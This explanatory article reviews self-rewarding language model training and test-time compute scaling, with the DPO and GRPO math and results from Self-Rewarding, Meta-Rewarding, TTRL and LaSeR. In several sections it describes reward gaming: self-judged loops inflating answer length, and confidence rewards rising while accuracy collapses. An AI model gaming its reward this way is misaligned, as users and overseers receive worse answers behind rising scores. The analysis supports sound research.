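# Self-Rewarding Language Models and Test-Time Compute: How the Reported Gains Arise and Whether They Last

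## What is claimed, and what would count as a gain in capability?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. They then usually train it on good answers written by people, and after that on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. These later stages depend on human labour, which is expensive and does not scale well. In the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add that once a model is about as good as the people who label its answers, their labels may no longer contain much information about how to improve it.

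Two methods are claimed to improve a model's answers without more labels or a larger model. In self-rewarding training, the model answers questions, a score computed from the model itself ranks the answers, and training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In the best-known result, from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a model's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a chat benchmark rose from 9.94% to 20.44% after two rounds of training on its own judgments.

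Test-time compute scaling uses more computation on each question without changing the trained model. The model can generate several independent answers (parallel sampling) or use more tokens on one line of work (sequential reasoning). The main claim for this approach comes from Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), who report in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* that extra computation let a small model beat one about 14 times larger on problems where the small model already had some success.

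The two methods also differ in when they use compute. Training uses it once, however many questions the model goes on to answer, while test-time methods use extra compute on every question. For example, a system that votes over 40 answers has to generate all 40 each time. If training takes $C$ units of compute and the test-time method adds $c$ units per question, the test-time method uses less compute in total only for fewer than $C/c$ questions.

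### Sampling and chains of thought

A program produces an answer by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token. Higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be picked, so two runs on the same question can end in different answers. The best setting depends on the number of attempts. For one small model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found 0.2 best for a single attempt and 0.8 best for a hundred, because varied attempts are more useful when only one has to succeed.

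A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. One problem in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Asked for the answer alone, a model gave 27. When the prompt included worked examples, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer. Writing more steps also means more computation, since the model does a fixed amount per token, but this does not seem to explain the whole improvement. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, accuracy was about the same as without a chain of thought.

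### Counting right answers: pass@1, pass@k and maj@n

When a model samples several answers to each question, its accuracy can be measured in several ways. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Maj@n is the accuracy when the most common of $n$ sampled answers is taken as the model's answer.

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. The first is the apple problem. In the second, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. The samples below are invented.

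| Question | Correct answer | Ten sampled answers | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 | maj@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 27, 27, 3, 29, 49, 17 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1 | right |
| Cookies | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 12 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1 | wrong |

The model answers each question correctly in four of ten samples, so pass@1 and pass@k are the same for both, but the vote gets only the apple problem right. The wrong answers to the apple problem are scattered, so the correct answer, 9, wins with four votes. On the cookie problem, half the samples share one misreading (four dozen cookies in all), so the wrong answer, 3, wins. If these proportions reflect the model's real probabilities, a vote over a thousand samples would almost certainly be right on the apple problem and wrong on the cookie problem.

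The pass@2 figures come from a formula that Chen and colleagues recommend. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. Here it is 15/45, so the estimate is $1 - 15/45 \approx 0.67$. The more obvious calculation, $1-(1-0.4)^2 = 0.64$, is biased.

This kind of voting goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on the final answer more than mistaken ones do. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

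A user can't get the pass@k score directly, because it assumes that someone who knows the right answer picks it from the k samples. One of Chen and colleagues' models wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of problems in 100 tries per problem, but when they kept only the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, it worked for 44.5%. A verifier is meant to close that gap. It is a program or model that scores candidate answers, or the steps within them, so that one can be chosen.

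### How a reward changes a model

A reward is a number attached to an answer. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning samples answers from the model, scores them, and moves the parameters along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

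The gradient on the right is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely, and the reward $r$ sets how hard to push.

Most of the work on reasoning in the following sections uses a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the four correct apple answers get about +1.22 each and the six wrong ones about −0.82. If all ten answers earned the same reward, every value would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

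Left alone, this procedure will chase the reward wherever it leads, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

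where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Not everyone keeps the penalty: *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration.

None of this mathematics depends on where the reward comes from. A ground-truth reward compares the answer with a known correct one. Self-rewarding training does without the known answer and uses something the model can supply:

- a judge-based reward, which is a score the model writes for its own answer when a prompt asks it to act as a judge;
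- an agreement reward, which is 1 for an answer that matches the most common answer among the model's own samples and 0 otherwise;
- a confidence reward, computed from the probabilities the model gives its own output.

On the cookie problem, the model would receive an agreement reward for answering 3. An outside check, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, would not have that weakness because it does not depend on the model's judgment.

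### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Some training data consists of comparisons instead of scores. A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

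$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad m(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The term $m(y_w)$ compares the preferred answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made that answer more likely. The term $m(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference is the margin by which training has favoured the preferred answer, and $\beta$ scales it. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the scaled margin into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference. The minus sign and logarithm make the loss large when that probability is small, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs.

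At the start the two models are identical, so $m$ is zero for both answers, $\sigma(0)=0.5$ and the loss is 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order change its parameters the most.

The formula follows from the KL-penalised objective above. The model that maximises that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of preferences, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the extra term cancels. The resulting loss uses information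 about which answer is better, but not about whether either is good. Rafailov and colleagues took the preferences from people, whereas Yuan and colleagues used the model's own scores to decide which answer is $y_w$.

### The benchmarks

Five tests come up repeatedly.

- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and the win rate is the average probability it gives to the tested model's answer being the better one, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe.
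- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. About 1,000 of them form the test.
- MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition problems.
- AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students. It yields 30 problems a year, so on one year's set a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.
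- GPQA asks 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access 34%. Many papers report only the Diamond subset of 198 questions.

AlpacaEval is the odd one out, because its questions have no answer key and the score is another model's opinion.

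### What a higher score can mean

An artefact of the test can raise a score without any change in what the model can do. Dubois and colleagues took one GPT-4 model and changed only the instruction about length. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. When they estimated statistically what the judge would have preferred at equal length, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. This matters for the headline result of self-rewarding training, because the answers of Yuan and colleagues' model more than doubled in length while its win rate doubled.

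A gain can also be real even if the model is only making better use of abilities it already had. Voting is the clearest case, because it leaves the model unchanged. Training can have the same effect through sharpening, which moves probability towards answers the model already favoured without adding answers it could not produce before. A user who wants one answer is better off either way, and for many purposes that is enough. Yuan and colleagues write that their training mainly helps models to "better utilize their existing knowledge".

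The most ambitious reading of a higher score is that the model now solves problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, proposed a test. If training has only sharpened the model, pass@1 rises, but the original model catches up when both get a large number of attempts, $k$. If training has let the model solve new problems, it should stay ahead at large $k$. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with ground-truth rewards, and the original models overtook the trained ones once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. Distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, widened the range of problems solved.

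The test has two weaknesses. First, a wrong argument can reach the right answer by luck, and this happens more often with more attempts. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the original model had solved and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them, so luck explains little there. Second, random typing would eventually solve any problem, so "could not solve before" is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. The finding is also disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) asserts in its title that training can take a model beyond its base.

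With parallel sampling, accuracy cannot exceed pass@n, because if none of the samples is correct, neither a vote nor a verifier can choose a correct one. Sequential reasoning does not have this limit, since a longer chain of thought may reach an answer that shorter ones never would.

### How a gain can fail to last

More training may undo the gain through collapse, the stage of self-rewarding training at which the self-given reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls. *ScalePRM* (2025) shows this with a confidence reward. The reward climbed throughout, but average pass@16 on MATH-500 and two years of AIME collapsed after 150 steps as the model learned to be confidently wrong. Pass@1 alone can also miss a loss. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on GSM8K solutions, its accuracy with one guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved within 100 guesses peaked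 in the first few passes through the data and then dropped. Yuan and colleagues stopped after three iterations, too early to rule out either problem.

A gain may also vanish on new questions if the model's training data contained the benchmark's questions or answers. This is called contamination, and it lets a model score well by remembering answers instead of reasoning. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 test problems by hand to avoid this, because their model had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, where more than ten repositories already held solutions to problems from one popular programming contest.

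Gains also run out on harder questions. Snell and colleagues saw very little benefit from test-time compute on the most difficult problems in their set, where a larger model was a better use of compute.

Finally, transfer is improvement on tasks other than those on which a method was trained or tuned. The AlpacaEval win rate of Yuan and colleagues' model doubled, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *DeepSeekMath* is more encouraging, although its reward came from a separate model. Reinforcement learning on questions related to GSM8K and MATH improved results on every benchmark tried, including Chinese ones. All of these benchmarks tested mathematics, so the results are weak evidence of transfer to law or medicine.

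## How does a model train on its own judgments?

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, had the model they were training both write answers and grade them. The usual method trains a separate reward model on human preferences and then freezes it, so the reward model stops improving. The researchers hoped that a single model would get better at answering and grading together.

### The original loop

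*Self-Rewarding Language Models* starts from Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The seed examples came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. The researchers used 3,200 instructions with top-ranked answers to teach the model to answer, and built 1,630 examples to teach it to judge. Open Assistant has rankings but no written judgments, so to build the judging examples, they had a model trained only on the 3,200 instructions and their answers write a justification and a score for each answer. They kept the judgments whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

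After this seed training, each round had five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new instructions in the style of the seed ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model scored every answer out of five, three times over, and the researchers averaged the three scores.
4. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one of a pair and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. If the two tied, the pair was dropped.
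5. DPO trained the model on the pairs, and the result went into the next round.

The judging prompt tells the model to score an answer out of five by adding one point at a time. An answer earns a point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point is for a clear, well-organised answer in the voice of an AI assistant, and the fifth is for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model must write a short justification before it gives the score. With an earlier prompt, which described five levels of quality and asked the model to choose one, the model ranked pairs of answers as people had only 26.6% of the time, against 65.1% with the additive prompt.

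The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The rejected answers were necessary, because when the researchers instead added 11,254 answers with perfect scores to ordinary supervised training, the new model did no better than the baseline. Without the judging examples, the model gave most answers a 4, and so many pairs tied that only 541 were left for the first round.

### What improved and what did not

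| | After seed training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code, reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
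| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 85.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The model's judging improved mostly before the self-training loop began. Training on judging examples derived from human data raised its agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added another 3.0. The later gain is still interesting because the loop contained no further examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions in general, it also gets better at following the instruction to judge.

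GPT-4 graded both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. As a check, human raters compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and the trained model's advantage over the baseline grew with each round. This supports GPT-4's grades, although the sample was small and the raters were the paper's authors.

The gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to seed instructions that contained little of either. Scores on ARC, HellaSwag and Natural Questions fell slightly. On ARC and HellaSwag, the tester selects the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the model writes nothing, so these falls may be weak evidence about the quality of its written answers. This explanation does not apply to Natural Questions, where the model has to produce the answer, but the final model still scored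 well above the original Llama 2's 25.3% on that test.

The loop also had a lot of outside help. People wrote the seed answers and supplied the rankings behind the judging examples. The new instructions came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations. The researchers used it mainly to save time, since they found that the self-trained models could also write new instructions. They also had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on 253 validation prompts, and used the results to decide when to stop each round. The use of an outside judge matters most for whether the gains last, because it lets researchers end a round before training on the model's own reward makes the model worse.

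### Why length matters when a model is the grader

A preference for long answers, like GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, is a fixed bias in a single evaluation, but it compounds when a model with that preference grades its own training data. If two answers are equally good and the judge scores the longer one higher, that one becomes the preferred answer in the training pair. DPO then makes long answers more likely, so the next round's candidates are longer, and the judge again picks the longest. The final test doesn't reveal the problem if its grader is another language model with the same bias. The reward and the benchmark score can then both rise while the answers get no better.

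In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of the ordinary self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the judge's preference at equal length, rose from 23.5% to 26.7% after one round but fell to 24.0% after three, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from longer answers. Yuan and colleagues reported no length-controlled figure, so their results don't show how much of the doubling of Llama 2's win rate also came from longer answers.

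The bias can be reduced when the pairs are chosen. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University treat answers with nearly equal scores as equally good. With $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ as the best and worst scores for a prompt, the top tier is every answer that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min},$$

and the preferred answer is the shortest one in that tier. The rejected answer is the longest one in a matching bottom tier. Suppose the best answer scores 4.6, the worst scores 3.6 and $\rho$ is 0.4. The top tier then starts at 4.2, so a 1,500-character answer with a score of 4.5 beats a 2,400-character answer with a score of 4.6.

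Four rounds of the ordinary loop with this kind of control raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 25.5% to 35.5%, while its answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. So self-judgment can produce a gain that length does not explain, at least when GPT-4 is the grader.

### Training the judge as well

The ordinary loop trains the model to answer, and its judging improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding* also has the model compare two of its own judgments and say which is more accurate. For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and judges each one 11 times. The method selects the answer whose scores vary the most, where the judge is least sure, and the model compares the judgments of that answer in pairs. It makes each comparison in both orders, because it may favour whichever judgment comes first. The comparisons give each judgment an Elo rating, as in chess.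 The highest- and lowest-rated judgments form a DPO pair, which the model trains on along with pairs of answers.

After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 39.4%, about 4 points higher than the ordinary loop with length control. The lead was smaller on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, at 29.1% against 27.3%, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each. The judge's agreement with people, measured on 190 Open Assistant prompts, did not follow the same trend as the win rate.

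| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Agreement peaked in the second round and ended where it had started. The researchers suspect that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, which increasingly differed from the human-written answers in the test. The model also became biased toward higher scores when comparing judgments. After one round of training, it chose the judgment with the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%. Training on those choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. For the last two rounds, the researchers trained only on pairs of answers.

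The win rate nevertheless kept climbing. This may be because a judge that agrees with people 63% of the time is still good enough to learn from, or because GPT-4, which graded the benchmark, favors some of the same qualities in responses as the judge does. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on pairs the judge had picked rose from 61.7% to 64.5%, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

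### When a model's two opinions conflict

A model trained with DPO can rank answers in two ways: through its written judgments and through the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which grows as training makes an answer more probable. The two rankings should match. Zhou and colleagues found that in the ordinary loop they disagreed on about half of all pairs, as expected by chance. Disagreement was nearly as common on pairs the model had just trained on. On those pairs, the implicit reward mostly reflects the labels from the previous round, so the model's current judgments often contradicted the earlier judgments it was trained on.

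The remedy is to add a loss that pulls the two sets of preferences together whenever one of them is more than 70% confident, and then to run DPO only on the pairs where they agree. The loss includes a term that stops both from settling at 50–50. The judge's preference is averaged over two prompts and both orders of the answers, and a length penalty partly corrects the bias towards long answers.

| Length-controlled win rate | Before | After three rounds |
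|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary loop | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B, external reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B, consistent rewards | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ordinary loop | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, consistent rewards | 22.1% | 35.0% |

Two judgments from one model can agree and both be wrong, so consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also tested the judges on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. Labels on which both methods agreed were more accurate than labels from either method alone. The ordinary loop's written judgments were right on only about 50% of pairs for Mistral-7B and 60% for the Instruct version. That may be why the loop improved these models so little when it had seemed to work on Llama 2 70B, whose judge was much better. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed under any of the methods.

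### Judging mathematics step by step

Scoring a response out of five suits open-ended tasks, such as writing a recipe, better than mathematical proofs. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge of mathematics. Its agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single step. They rebuilt the self-rewarding loop around these step comparisons. At each step, the model proposes six candidates and judges them against one another. The candidate with the most wins continues the solution and is also paired with the one with the fewest wins for DPO training.

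The experiments used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models already specialised in mathematics. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| | Base model | After seed training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary loop | 36.1% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, step by step | 36.1% | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, ordinary loop | 48.6% | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, step by step | 48.6% | 55.9% | 60.6% |

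The averages give small tests as much weight as large ones. For the 72B model, about four fifths of the gain after seed training comes from AIME and AMC, two school competitions with 70 problems in total. The model solved eight more of those problems, and it gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points on each of the other four benchmarks. The 7B result is more reliable because accuracy on the much larger MATH test rose by 3.8 points, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary loop.

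Seed training accounts for more of the improvement than self-judgment does, and it relied on stronger outside help than Yuan and colleagues had used. OpenAI's o1 divided 28,889 worked solutions into steps. A separate reward model, trained on a public dataset of step-by-step labels called PRM800K, picked out good and bad steps, and o1 wrote example judgments. Training on these examples raised the 7B model's accuracy as a judge from 57.2% to 92.8%. After three rounds of the loop, the model's answers had improved, but its accuracy as a judge was 92.2%.

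### Using self-judgment when answering

A model that can judge its own work can also use that ability after training, but simply asking it to check an answer and fix any mistakes often makes the answer worse. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B to revise its answers to MATH-500, and accuracy fell from 65.4% to 51.4%. The model corrected wrong answers on 1.4% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.4%, because it tended to change its answers whether or not they were right.

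One method described as self-rewarding trains a model to judge its answer first and revise it only if the verdict is "wrong". The training examples come from many answers and verdicts sampled from the model, keeping only verdicts that match the known truth and revisions that reach the right answer. Other examples come from telling the model that some of its correct answers are wrong and keeping the cases in which it returns to the correct answer anyway. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model based on whether its final answer matches the ground truth. The training is therefore not self-rewarding, despite the name, because the model's own verdicts guide it only when it answers.

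On MATH-500, the finished model got 75.8% of the problems right at the first attempt and 80.2% after correction, and it changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 0.4% of them. The fairest comparison is with a model that had the same kind of reinforcement learning but answered only once. That model scored 79.4%, so correction added just 0.8 points on MATH-500. It added 3.9 points on the harder OlympiadBench, and both gains required extra tokens.

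The model's verdicts on its own solutions limit the method. On MATH-500, the model recognised 98.6% of its correct solutions but only 47.6% of its wrong ones, so it left more than half of its mistakes alone. In a separate experiment with a Llama 3 model, correction raised accuracy on MATH from 37.1% to 40.3%. When Xiong and colleagues replaced that model's verdicts with correct ones, accuracy reached 46.8%, which shows that the model could fix many mistakes it had failed to detect.

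Writing out a verdict also takes time. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, get one from a single extra token. They choose a token $z$ that the model never normally uses, and read off the probability that it would come next after the finished answer. The score is

$$r_s = \beta_v\big[\log \pi_\theta(z\mid x,y) - c\big],$$

where $c$ is the average log-probability of that token under the reference model. An added loss trains this score towards 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, using known answers.

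The formula is DPO's implicit reward, applied to a one-token verdict instead of the whole answer. For a whole answer, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens and grows in size with length, which makes it unreliable because wrong solutions tend to be longer. It also differs from the true reward by a term that is hard to compute, but for a token this rare, that term is almost exactly zero. For the Qwen model, $c$ is −23 and $\beta_v$ is 0.1, so the log-probability should rise to −13 for a correct solution and stay at −23 for a wrong one. Even −13 is a probability of about two in a million, so the token almost never appears in the text and the extra training barely changes the model's answers.

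Yang and colleagues compared LaSeR with plain GRPO on up to five mathematics benchmarks. The verification score in the table is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy at judging its correct solutions and its accuracy at judging its wrong ones, so a model can't score well by labelling every solution correct.

| | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, LaSeR | Verification, GRPO | Verification, LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
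| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8 | 77.6 |

The models became far better at recognising their own mistakes but only slightly better at mathematics. On the Qwen model's solutions, its own one-token judgments were about as accurate as those of a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 80.0. The researchers also gave the self-score a weight of one tenth in the training reward. Without it, accuracy was 1.6 points lower for the Qwen model and less than half a point lower for the other two.

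The model's judgments of its own answers were less reliable outside mathematics. When Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general reasoning questions, its verification score during training reached only 65 to 70, and its scores for correct and wrong GPQA answers overlapped heavily. Mixing the self-score into the reward made the model worse here, so they left it out. The resulting model was about as accurate as one trained with GRPO alone, although weighting its votes by the self-score still helped somewhat.

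## How can agreement or confidence serve as a reward?

The ordinary self-rewarding loop, in which the model writes judgments of its own answers, brought little improvement in mathematics. Agreement and confidence rewards need no judging prompt, because a program can compute them from the sampled answers and their probabilities.

### Training on the vote

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, turns majority voting into a reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use this loop:

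1. The model samples 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final results and takes the most common one as the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the answers for training and gives each an agreement reward, 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the model. When the same question comes round again, the updated model votes afresh.

TTRL trains on the unlabelled questions of the same benchmark it is then tested on, and the researchers ran it on one benchmark at a time. It never uses the correct answers, but its scores are still not comparable with those of a model that has not seen the questions before. The method also uses a lot of compute on each question. On AIME 2024, the researchers trained for 80 episodes, so if an episode is one pass through the questions, the model wrote about 5,000 answers to each. TTRL is therefore partly self-rewarding training, because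 it changes the model, and partly test-time compute, because it uses the computation on the questions someone wants answered. Another method, SRT, uses the same reward.

### What a wrong vote teaches

Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model gives ten answers. Three are 15, one is 12, and the other six are all different. The vote selects 15, which is wrong, but six of the ten rewards are still correct, because the six scattered answers are also wrong and get no reward.

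| Answers | Reward from the vote | Reward from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Three that say 15 | 1 | 0 |
| One that says 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Six scattered errors | 0 | 0 |

Six of the ten rewards are correct because a wrong answer that differs from the wrong label gets no reward, just as it would if the label were right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the vote gave the right label for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's errors were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total.

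The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a reward can be correct for most answers and still teach the model nothing. In the example, giving every answer a reward of 0 would be correct nine times out of ten. On AIME, where the model was right about 13% of the time, it would be correct about 87% of the time. In the example, GRPO gives the three answers of 15 a value of about +1.53 and the other seven, including the right one, about −0.65. The update discourages six wrong answers but also moves the model towards 15 and away from 12. Most of TTRL's benefit presumably comes from the questions on which the vote is right, and from anything the model learns on them that helps with the others.

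### The results

The table gives pass@1 before and after training, in percent. AMC is a school competition somewhat easier than AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
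| Qwen3-8B, not in thinking mode | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |

Every model in the table improved on AMC and MATH-500. AIME results varied more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the equivalent of about eight problems, Llama 3.1 8B fewer than two, and Mistral-Nemo none. On GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, the gains were small, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three random seeds and found similar results. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 41.1% on AIME and fell from 23.5% to 21.2% on GPQA.

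Some of the improvement on MATH-500 may come from learning to finish an answer. On the easiest of the five difficulty levels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 2,339 tokens per answer before training, against a limit of 3,072, and got 25.9% right. After training on those problems, it averaged 624 tokens and got 71.2% right. The gain shrank from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of relevant prior knowledge. Contamination of the Qwen models could also explain part of their advantage.

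### Beating the starting model's vote

If the labels came from a single vote at the start, a model that learned them perfectly would only match the starting model's maj@n score. TTRL can exceed that score because it repeats the vote as the model changes. On the cookie problem, five samples in ten gave 3 and four gave the right answer, 6, so the first vote rewards the wrong answer. But updates on other questions may make careful reading more common. If this changes one sample from 3 to 6, the right answer wins the next vote by five to four, and the model is then rewarded for giving it.

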